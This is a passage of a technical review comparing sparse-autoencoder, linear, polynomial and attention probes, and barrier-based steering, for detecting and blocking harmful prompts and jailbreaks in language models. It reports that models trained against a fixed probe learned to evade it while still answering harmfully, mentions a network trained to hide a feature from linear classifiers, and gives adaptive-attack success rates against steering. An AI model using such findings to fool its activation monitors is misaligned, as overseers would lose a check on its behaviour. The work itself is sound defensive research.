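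Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks under distribution shift, such as a new language or misspelled names. Logistic regression on raw activations again generalized better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. The AUROC fell because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all, which means the SAE had learned something narrower than the concept the task needed.

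In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 training prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test the probes on data unlike the training set, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making alarming prompts harmless.

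A linear probe on raw activations scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on shifted ones. No single SAE feature fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did, but they performed noticeably worse than the raw-activation probe on the shifted prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Smith and colleagues also measured what reconstruction loses by training a linear probe on the rebuilt activations. Its AUROC was 0.0018 lower than the raw probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. Testing only on familiar data, as Uehara and colleagues did, could therefore easily miss the effect of the lost information.

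Smith and colleagues responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. In a comment, Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that even a perfect SAE might not win this kind of comparison. Marks argued that the experiments test whether a classifier generalizes better when it uses only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. This is a good defence of SAEs as tools for understanding a model, but not as safety encoders, which are only useful if classifiers built on them work well.

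### Two cases where SAE features won

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports the clearest success, though in detecting personal data rather than harmful requests. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train its probes only on synthetic messages, but it tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B found more of the personal data in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

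Goodfire's main probes were nonlinear. It used a random forest on the SAE features and boosted trees on the raw activations, having found that these worked better than logistic regression. Such trees usually test one coordinate at a time, which suits SAE features, each meant to represent one concept, better than raw activations, which may spread a concept over thousands of coordinates. Goodfire also tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. These performed closer to the SAE probes but still worse. The SAE probes had no advantage in English-only tests on synthetic data. On real messages, a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched or beat them.

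The other success comes from one of the models in Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. Each dataset in turn served as the test set for a probe trained on the others, except that two similar ones stayed together. All the probes in this table used logistic regression:

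| Model | Measure on unseen datasets | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The SAE features may have helped on Gemma partly by improving the threshold. The raw probe on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.920, slightly above the one on Llama 3.1 8B, yet its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. It evidently ranked prompts well, but its threshold was wrong for new datasets. Comparing the AUROCs of the raw and SAE probes on Gemma would show whether the SAE features improved the ranking or only the threshold.

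Results on individual datasets varied even more than the averages. On Llama 3.3 70B, the SAE probe detected every attack in InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, while the raw probe at the same layer detected 28.7%. On Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds of probe detected nearly all of these attacks.

### Reading the features to find shortcuts

SAE features can make shortcuts easier for a probe to learn as well as easier to see. Fomin trained a classifier on layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B to tell which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 86.4% with raw activations. A safety probe can use the same dataset cues as a shortcut, because many of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts.

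Fomin looked for such shortcuts by checking how much each feature's weight changed when one dataset was left out of training. Among the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 on Gemma depended strongly on a particular dataset. Removing them barely changed performance, lowering AUROC by 0.1 points out of 100 on Llama and raising accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on Gemma. Other features apparently contained much of the same information.

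Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability is to let people choose which features a probe may use, based on what the features mean. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to rate each feature's relevance. Dropping the lowest-rated features raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

Reading the features worked better for repairing the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature responding to question marks was among the best at separating Alpaca from HarmBench, because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training, which probably helps explain why their linear probe did so well on new prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended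 in a full stop. They first saw it through an SAE feature, but they also found it by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary linear probe scored highest.

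## Do curved boundaries detect more than linear probes?

A probe can use a curved boundary on the raw activations, whereas sparse autoencoders change the features and keep the boundary flat. On harmful prompts, a curved boundary usually raises detection scores by about one point out of 100. Choosing a better layer can add as much, and on very long inputs, how the probe combines its token scores matters far more. Curved boundaries help more with a few categories of harm and with labels that depend on how two features combine.

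### A polynomial built on a linear probe

Oldfield and colleagues propose a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts with a linear probe's score, w·h + b, and adds terms for products of coordinates, which let one coordinate change the effect of another. Second-degree terms cover pairs of coordinates, third-degree terms cover triples, and so on up to the fifth degree.

Giving every product its own weight is impractical. An activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so the second degree would need about 29 million weights and the fifth about 4.5 × 10¹⁸. Oldfield and colleagues use a low-rank form instead:

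score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · h)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ a learned weight. With two coordinates,

(u₁x + u₂y)² = u₁²x² + 2u₁u₂xy + u₂²y²

so squaring the score along one direction already gives the product xy a weight. The whole classifier needs 256 extra directions. On Gemma it has about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

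The researchers train one degree at a time, starting with ordinary logistic regression. They then freeze w and b, train the second-degree terms to correct the remaining errors, and freeze those terms before training the third degree. This makes the score usable after any number of degrees. When they trained all the degrees together, scores that used only the first few were unreliable.

The classifier can therefore stop early on easy inputs. After each degree, it converts the score so far into a probability with the sigmoid function. It stops if the probability is far enough from one half, for example below 10% or above 90%, and otherwise computes the next degree. Most prompts never reach the later terms. On Gemma, stopping early often performed as well as the full polynomial, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt on average than the linear probe.

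### Two squares solve the owner-and-stranger rule

No linear probe can learn the earlier rule that an agent should give a key to its owner and withhold it from a stranger. Oldfield and colleagues rescale each coordinate to average zero before training, which here turns the values 0 and 1 into −1 and 1. The safe cases are then (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the unsafe ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Both classes average to (0, 0), so logistic regression gives every case a score of zero, or a probability of 50%. All four cases therefore go on to the second degree, where two directions are enough to separate the classes. The direction (1, −1) has weight 1, and (1, 1) has weight −1.

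| Case | (x, y) | Linear score | (x − y)² | (x + y)² | Score after degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, key withheld (safe) | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Owner, key handed over (safe) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Owner, key withheld (unsafe) | (1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Stranger, key handed over (unsafe) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

A score of +4 corresponds to a probability of 98% and −4 to 2%, so the classifier can stop there. A single squared term wouldn't have worked, because it has the same sign everywhere and the linear stage contributed nothing to offset it. In the real experiments too, one direction per degree often failed to improve reliably on the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend using at least about 32 directions per degree.

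### About one point on WildGuardMix

WildGuardMix is a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to mislead a classifier. Oldfield and colleagues compared the polynomial with a linear probe and a neural network with about as many parameters as the polynomial. The table shows F1 on the test set.

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Polynomial | Polynomial's gain over linear |
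|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The polynomial gained an average of 0.9 points over the linear probe and 0.3 over the neural network. A simpler probe that used only pairwise products gained 0.5 on average, and on Llama it beat the polynomial.

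The paper's introduction highlights gains on "particular categories of harmful prompts", where accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points over the linear probe and up to 6 over a neural network. These are the largest single-category gains, from one layer of Gemma. The 10-point gains were on private information about individuals and on social stereotypes and discrimination. Such categories plausibly need products, since a name or an address is harmless until someone combines it with a particular purpose. But the test set has only about 1,700 prompts across all categories, so the differences are noisy, and picking the largest of them exaggerates the gain.

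Part of the average gain may also come from the choice of layer. The table uses the better of two layers for each model, which was layer 16 for Llama. When Oldfield and colleagues tried six layers on Llama, both methods did best on validation data at layer 12. At that layer, the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test set and the polynomial scored 84.78. The polynomial's lead fell from 1.24 points at layer 16 to 0.16 at layer 12, where the linear probe also did slightly better than the polynomial had at layer 16.

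Both methods scored much lower on the separate test set than on validation data, which came from the same pool as the training data. The linear probe's average F1 fell from 96.5 to 85.9 and the polynomial probe's from 97.8 to 86.7, drops far larger than the difference between the two methods.

### A larger gain on unfamiliar prompts

The best evidence for the polynomial comes from a test on other datasets, again with one layer of Gemma. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, F1 was 46.3 for the linear probe, 53.0 for a neural network and 57.7 for the polynomial. A poorly chosen threshold for the linear probe can't explain the polynomial's whole lead over it, because the polynomial did better on both kinds of error. It caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts, compared with 78.7% for the linear probe, and flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones (about 380 prompts), compared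 with 12.5% (about 590).

The gain was smaller on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where F1 rose from 66.3 to 69.0. On 200 HarmBench prompts, the linear probe missed two and the polynomial probe missed none. Some of the false alarms also reflect different rules about what to allow. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat counts as harmless. These results go against the common expectation that a more flexible probe must do worse on new data, and someone should repeat the tests on more models.

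Oldfield and colleagues also present the polynomial as easier to interpret than a neural network, because it shows how much each pair of neurons contributed. When a prompt asked for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the score after two degrees was 18.11. The pairs they list as the largest contributors added 0.005 each, so a reviewer would have to read thousands of pairs to account for the decision. They acknowledge that these explanations are too dense for people to read easily.

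### Curvature across tokens

The polynomial applies a curved test to the average of all the token activations, so it can represent an interaction between features. A different detector, which scores each token with a linear probe and then combines the scores nonlinearly, can find a short harmful passage in a long text.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, nearly all of which score −1, and a detector flags anything above zero.

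| Text | Average score | Highest single score | Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one stray token at +6 | −0.99 | +6 | −0.3 |
| Harmful, with a ten-token passage at +3 | −0.96 | +3 | +3 |

The average misses the harmful passage. The maximum detects it but also flags the harmless text, with a higher score. Only the ten-token window classifies both correctly. A curved function of the average activation is also unlikely to detect the passage, because the passage hardly changes the average.

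Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses this kind of nonlinearity but keeps each token's score linear. During training, it averages the scores over a sliding window so that one stray token can't cause a whole answer to be flagged. It also gives more weight in the training loss to positions where the probe's harm scores are highest.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results on long inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. The long test prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

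Several of the probes use attention, which learns how much weight to give each token. This helps on short texts but can fail on very long ones. If a text has 900,000 ordinary tokens and ten harmful ones, and each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens still get only about 1% of the total weight. The researchers chose the rolling attention probe, which applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

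| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The ordinary and rolling attention probes both pass each token through the same kind of small neural network, so both can draw curved boundaries for individual tokens. Changing how the probe combined tokens cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 3%. A linear score for each token was enough to catch 98% of long attacks when the probe took the highest moving average of those scores, but this probe raised false alarms on long harmless prompts and on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

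The remaining gap between that linear probe and the rolling attention probe could come from the curved token scores, the attention or the type of window. Testing rolling attention with linear token scores would have separated these explanations, but Kramár and colleagues didn't run that test.

Training on long prompts worked as well as changing the architecture, but it made training take 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers kept two, and both pick out extreme values across tokens, much as a maximum does.

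The rolling attention probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while the linear probe with the moving average missed 14% but flagged far more harmless prompts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the roughly 8% of prompts on which the rolling probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Like the polynomial's early stopping, this reserves extra computation for uncertain prompts, but it uses a language model instead of higher-degree terms.

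### Training a model against its detectors

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares detectors that are used to train a model as well as monitor it. The model writes answers, a detector scores their activations, and training pushes the scores towards the safe side while limiting other changes to the model. The paper separately varies whether the detector is linear or has a ReLU encoder like SaP's, and whether it has one facet or 16.

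When the detector stayed fixed, the model learned to evade it. The activations of harmful and harmless answers all shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones to the safe side of the boundary, but the model kept giving harmful answers. Updating the detector after every training step made the answers much less harmful. With these updates, the four detectors gave similar trade-offs between safety and usefulness, and their curves largely overlapped. Changing the number of nonlinear facets from 1 to 64 also made little difference.

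However, the 16-facet nonlinear polytope often looked better at the checkpoints the researchers selected. The table gives the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of answers to 40 dangerous requests. Before training, the average was 0.73 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour.

| Model | How the detector kept up | One linear probe | 16-facet nonlinear polytope |
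|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | updated from its previous weights | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | updated from its previous weights | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | retrained from scratch | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The paper emphasizes the polytope's lead with updated detectors, but the order reverses on Llama when the detector is retrained from scratch, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. Low harmfulness also doesn't mean the answers were good. The trained models almost never refused outright, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were garbled.

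A second experiment trained Qwen3 14B to be honest under pressure and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with the nonlinear polytope and 75% with 16 linear facets. If the differences between detectors are real, they suggest that using more tests helps more than using curved ones.

Harmfulness and dishonesty also stayed linearly readable. New linear probes trained on the finished models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99. Training against a nonlinear detector therefore didn't make the information readable only by nonlinear detectors. This is reassuring because the small network described earlier did learn to hide a feature from linear classifiers. However, that network was trained to hide the feature,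 whereas this method trained for better behaviour and limited how far the model could change.

### A label that favours curvature

The largest advantage for neural networks in these comparisons comes from *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three small models answer trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to tell whether that word correctly described the answer. With between 643,000 and 1.2 million training examples per model, a neural network beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. It also did best in five of six tests on other question sets. In the sixth, it scored 0.57, while a difference of means scored 0.67.

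The training set is large enough to rule out one common explanation, that the linear probes had too little data to correct for the spread within each class. But the label is an exclusive-or by design. "True" after a correct answer and "False" after a wrong one belong to the same class, as do handing the key to its owner and withholding it from a stranger. A linear probe can succeed only to the extent that the model has already combined the two facts. The result therefore shows that curved boundaries help when the label depends on how two facts combine, but it gives little evidence about whether correctness itself is stored in a curved form.

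Bhandari and colleagues chose this label so that probes couldn't rely on shortcuts such as answer length, and the label seems to have improved detection more than curved boundaries did. On one of the new question sets, a neural network probe for Gemma 2 2B reached an AUROC of 0.65 when trained on plain correct-or-wrong labels and 0.74 when trained on the new labels. The best linear probe trained on the new labels reached 0.70. The plain-label probes used activations from a different token, which may explain part of the difference between the two neural network results.

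### Weak baselines and small training sets

A badly fitted linear probe can make curved boundaries look much more useful than they are. On 12 public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, while their linear probe had 0.814. Logistic regression from the earlier comparison of sparse autoencoders reached 0.944 on the same datasets. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. The same problem may have affected the linear probes in their Gemini experiments.

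Linear methods also vary in performance. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the difference of means detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.834, while logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952. Correcting the difference of means with a covariance matrix stabilized for limited data raised its AUROC to 0.920, so accounting for the spread within each class closed most of the gap without a curved boundary.

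Flexible probes can overfit more easily. Oldfield and colleagues used enough training texts that a linear probe couldn't memorize random labels, but a polynomial with 1.4 million parameters perhaps could. They didn't test small training sets, where they expect both polynomials and neural networks to need stronger regularization. No one seems to have done a matched comparison of linear and flexible probes on a few hundred harmful prompts. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the neural network wrongly flagged most cleaned prompts, as the linear probes did.

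Results on moving probes between models also favour simple methods. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a neural network trained to imitate a guard model did worse than a linear probe on the same model and transferred poorly to other models. Rescaling the features for each new model fixed much of the transfer failure, but the network still caught fewer unsafe texts than the linear probe at low false alarm rates. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that the difference of means transferred at least as well as tuned logistic regression. More flexible mappings from one model's activations to another's fitted the matching texts more closely, but probes transferred worse.

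*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues theoretically that nonlinear probes can't solve detection in the worst case. If a hidden trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from random ones, a neural network can memorize the training examples but will do no better than chance on new ones. The argument is correct, but it applies to every efficient detector, including linear ones, so it is no reason to prefer a flat boundary. The paper accepts that nonlinear probes may help when the trigger is simpler.

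### When a curved detector has earned its place

The extra computation for a curved detector is rarely an obstacle, since even 1.4 million parameters are few next to a model with billions, and early stopping avoids using most of them. Labelled data are scarcer. There is little reason to expect a curved detector to help when there are only a few hundred examples from one or two sources, but it is worth trying with tens of thousands of varied examples, especially for categories where harm depends on a combination of features, such as personal information and the purpose of the request.

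The polynomial is easy to compare with a linear probe because its first stage is the linear probe. A developer can first choose the layer and the way of combining tokens for the linear probe, then add the second degree and compare the two on sources left out of training, at a false alarm rate they can tolerate. A gain that appears only on data from the training sources, or only in the best of a dozen categories, isn't a good reason to keep the extra terms. The ToxicChat result would be a good reason if it held up on other models.

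## Do curved boundaries steer models better?

Unlike a detector, a steering method has to use the boundary to choose which direction to move the activation. On a curved boundary, the best direction changes from place to place. The most detailed evidence on steering with curved boundaries comes from Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer method, which stopped nearly all ordinary jailbreaks on four small models. But when the researchers replaced the curved boundaries with flat ones, the method still achieved about 91% of the reduction in harmful answers.

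### Training the barriers

BarrierSteer uses four small neural networks where SaP uses facets. Each network turns an activation h into a number, bₖ(h), called a barrier. An activation counts as safe if all four numbers are at least zero.

Training penalizes mistakes as follows, with ε as a safety margin:

safe activation: the sum over all k of max(0, −bₖ(h))

unsafe activation: max(0, smallest bₖ(h) + ε)

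With a margin of ε = 0.5, a safe activation with the barrier values 0.4, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3 gets a penalty of 0.3, because one barrier wrongly rejects it. An unsafe activation with the values 0.8, 2.0, −0.6 and 1.1 gets no penalty, because one barrier rejects it by more than the margin. This loss treats safe and unsafe activations as SaP's does, but it has no entropy term, so a single barrier could end up rejecting most of the unsafe activations.

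The training data come from 320 harmful requests in HarmBench, which the researchers combined with nine attack methods. They recorded the model's activation at layer 20 for every token, which gave about 2.75 million activations per model. A classifier labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and every token in an answer received the answer's label. The same classifier later scored the steered answers. If it wrongly labels some kind of harmful text as safe, the barriers learn the same error, and the results won't reveal it.

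### A speed limit near the boundary

Control barrier functions come from engineering, where they keep robots and vehicles out of dangerous states. Suppose a car is b metres from a wall and may approach it at a speed of at most αb. With α = 1 per second, the car can drive at 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only at 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away. Because it has to keep slowing down as it gets closer, it never hits the wall.

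For an activation that moves with velocity u, the barrier b changes at the rate ∇b(h)·u, where the gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction in which b rises fastest. The speed limit becomes

∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0

This condition is linear in u even when b is a complicated neural network, so it is easy to solve. If the activation is already outside the safe set, b(h) is negative and the condition requires b to rise. Tran and colleagues call α the steering strength because a larger α then requires a faster return to the safe set.

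### From four barriers to one correction

Solving for four or more barriers at once is slow, so BarrierSteer merges them into one with a log-sum-exp formula:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + e^(−κb₂(h)) + …)

B smoothly approximates the smallest barrier and never exceeds it, so whenever B is at least zero, every barrier is too. For two barriers with values 0.5 and 2, B is 0.30 when κ = 1 and 0.50 when κ = 10. With K barriers, B is at most (ln K)/κ below the smallest one, which is 0.014 for the four barriers and κ = 100 used in the HarmBench experiments.

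BarrierSteer treats the step from one token to the next as one unit of time. The model's own velocity is u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, the activation it proposes for the current token minus the activation for the previous one. If any barrier rejects hₜ, the method looks for the velocity closest to u₀ that respects the speed limit. With g as the gradient of B, the answer is

u = u₀ + g · max(0, −(g·u₀ + αB)) / (g·g)

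and the corrected activation is hₜ₋₁ + u. This is much faster than SaP's gradient descent. On one set of HarmBench prompts, Qwen2 1.5B took 35 seconds to write its answers without steering, 39 seconds with BarrierSteer and 102 seconds with SaP.

### A correction that misses

The February and May 2026 versions of the paper measure the gradient at different points, and a small example shows how much this matters. Let b(h) = 1 − |h|², so the safe set is a disc of radius 1. Suppose the previous activation is (0.6, 0), which is safe, the proposed activation is (1.4, 0), which is unsafe, and the strength is 1.

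| | February rule | May rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient measured at | previous state, (0.6, 0) | proposed state, (1.4, 0) |
| Value of b there | 0.64 | −0.96 |
| Gradient there | (−1.2, 0) | (−2.8, 0) |
| Permitted horizontal move | at most 0.53 | at most −0.34 |
| Corrected state | (1.13, 0) | (0.26, 0) |
| Value of b after correction | −0.28, unsafe | 0.93, safe |

The February rule obeys the speed limit exactly but leaves the activation outside the disc, because it takes one large step using only the gradient at the starting point. If b kept falling at the rate given by the gradient at (0.6, 0), a move of 0.53 would lower it from 0.64 to zero. But b falls faster as the activation moves outwards, so the move lowers b to −0.28. If the activation moved continuously and the method updated the gradient at every instant, the activation would stop at about (0.87, 0), inside the disc.

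A flat barrier avoids this problem because its gradient is the same everywhere. From a safe state, one step with either rule ends in a safe state as long as the strength is at most 1. A curved boundary can fit more shapes, but it loses this guarantee.

The May rule gets the activation back inside the disc by overcorrecting. The nearest safe point to (1.4, 0) is (1, 0), 0.4 away, but the rule moves the activation by 1.14, to a point further in than where it started. The rule can also overshoot the disc. If the proposed activation were (4, 0), the correction would move it to about (−1.28, 0), outside the disc on the far side.

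The strength α also works differently in the two rules. Under the February rule, a larger α permits a faster approach from a safe state, and at α = 1.5 the example gets no correction. That contradicts the February results, in which attacks succeeded less often as α rose. The May version reprints those same results, so the revision may have corrected the description of the method rather than the method itself.

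Under the May rule, even a tiny α has a large effect. As α approaches zero, the rule still blocks any move that lowers b, as measured by the gradient at the proposed state, so the example's activation returns to (0.6, 0). This may be why a strength of 0.001 was enough to cut successful attacks on Qwen2 1.5B from 23.9% to 0.2%.

### What the theorem does and doesn't promise

BarrierSteer's theorem applies to activations that move continuously. The February version states that an activation that starts in the learned safe set stays there, and that one that starts outside approaches the set exponentially, with the violation shrinking by a factor of at least e^(−α) per unit of time. At a strength of α = 0.1, this guarantees a reduction of only about 10% per token, so the theorem can't explain the large effects in the experiments.

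A language model also computes a new activation for each token, so the method's "velocity" is the difference between one activation and the next, not a continuous motion. Even an activation well inside the learned safe set can lead to a harmful answer, because later layers process it further and because the barriers were trained on a limited set of labelled answers.

In the February version, Tran and colleagues claimed "provable guarantees on safe behavior". In the May version, they state that the method has no worst-case guarantee and that one correction might not end inside the safe set. In the abstract for ICML, the machine learning conference where they presented the work, they describe the guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property". That is an improvement, but even perfect barriers wouldn't make a single step equivalent to continuous motion.

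### Results on four models

The researchers tested on 80 HarmBench requests held out of training, with the same nine attack methods. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last column comes from an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work while the steering is on.

| Model | Unsteered | Safety reminder in the prompt | SaP | BarrierSteer | BarrierSteer, adaptive attack |
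|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 24.8 |

On the nine ordinary attacks, BarrierSteer clearly did best. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 1.7 points and hardly changed Gemma's scores for conversation and following instructions. SaP was weak in this comparison. On two of the models, it did worse than a written reminder to behave responsibly.

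The results varied between training runs, which matters because anyone who deployed these barriers would be using just one run. On Ministral, the attack success rate over five runs had a mean of 0.83% and a standard deviation of 1.86. Five numbers that can't be negative can have a standard deviation that large relative to their mean only if four of them are zero. So four runs stopped every attack, while in the fifth about 4% of all attacks succeeded, including 32.5% of those made with a method called AutoDAN.

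The paper is also unclear about which strength it used. It gives 0.01, but its results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the ones it lists for 0.1. The difference is large on Ministral, where 8.6% of ordinary attacks and 61% of adaptive ones succeeded at 0.01.

### The same method with flat barriers

BarrierSteer and SaP differ in their loss and steering rule as well as in their boundaries, so none of those results isolates the effect of curvature. A separate experiment on Qwen2 1.5B comes closer to isolating it. The researchers trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm in WildGuardMix, first as a five-layer network and then as a linear probe on the raw activation. They combined the 14 barriers in three ways and tested them on 1,120 new prompts. Without steering, 22.77% of the answers were harmful.

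| How the barriers were combined | Harmful answers, neural | Harmful answers, linear | Share of the neural reduction that linear barriers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two most violated | 10.60% | 12.44% | 85% |
| All of them, solved together | 1.82% | 8.87% | 66% |
| Merged with log-sum-exp | 0.86% | 2.89% | 91% |

Neural barriers did better than linear barriers in every row, so curvature seems to help. In the last row, they prevented about 23 more harmful answers out of 1,120 than linear barriers, which prevented about 223. The neural barriers used 83 million parameters, compared with about 21,500 for the linear barriers.

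How the barriers were combined mattered more than their shape. Merged linear barriers did far better than neural barriers when only the two most violated neural barriers were corrected. Results also depended on the smoothing parameter κ. The neural barriers allowed 0.86% harmful answers with κ = 0.01 but 4.26% with κ = 1, which is worse than the linear barriers in the table. The paper lists results for 12 values of κ with neural barriers but only one with linear barriers, so the linear barriers might improve with a different κ.

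With a κ of 0.01, the merged barrier B can also fall below the smallest of the 14 barriers by as much as ln 14/0.01, or about 264. If all 14 values were exactly zero, on the boundary, B would be about −264, and a strength of 1 would require a very large correction. The direction of that correction is a weighted average of the 14 gradients, and at this κ, two barriers whose values differ by 10 have weights that differ by only about 10%. Linear barriers have constant gradients, so the result is close to a push along one fixed direction. Unless the barrier values are in the hundreds, which would weaken these effects, most of the benefit in this experiment came from something very like ordinary activation addition with an adjustable size.

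The paper has no measure of usefulness for this experiment, so I put less weight on the size of either reduction than on the comparison between them. The experiment used a strength of 1. In the HarmBench experiments, which used different barriers and a different κ, the same model at that strength refused 77% of harmless XSTest prompts, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 38%. A model in that condition would produce few harmful answers whatever the shape of its boundaries. Comparing the two kinds of barrier at the same refusal rate on harmless prompts would be much more informative.

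Surprisingly, a neural barrier trained on just one category lowered the rate of harmful answers across all 14, to between 3.0% and 6.6%. Every single barrier did better than the method that could use all 14 but corrected only the two most violated. The categories seem to have much in common, as the studies of harm and refusal directions found, or else almost any strong push at this layer disrupts harmful answers.

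BarrierSteer also tests whether its success might come from knowing when to steer. On Gemma, the barriers served as a detector, and steering was applied only when one was violated. Activation addition then gave an attack success rate of 18.2%, barely below the unsteered 19.5%. Directional ablation lowered the rate to 12.5%, and BarrierSteer's own corrections lowered it to zero. The corrections therefore matter, but activation addition at this strength had almost no effect even when applied to every token. Stronger activation addition, triggered by the same detector, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

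### The price of stronger steering

The adaptive attack on Gemma still succeeded 53% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Stronger steering didn't lower this rate. At the six other strengths tested, from 0.001 to 1, the attack succeeded 64% to 73% of the time, so the 53% may be low by chance. Two tables in the paper give results for Gemma at the same strength and κ, but one gives 64% and the other 54%.

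On Ministral and Qwen, stronger steering did reduce adaptive attacks, but the models began to refuse harmless requests. These are the percentages of safe XSTest prompts refused:

| Model | Strength 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44 | 43 | 45 | 49 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 29 | 60 | 67 | 77 |
| Ministral 8B | 15 | 21 | 68 | 58 |

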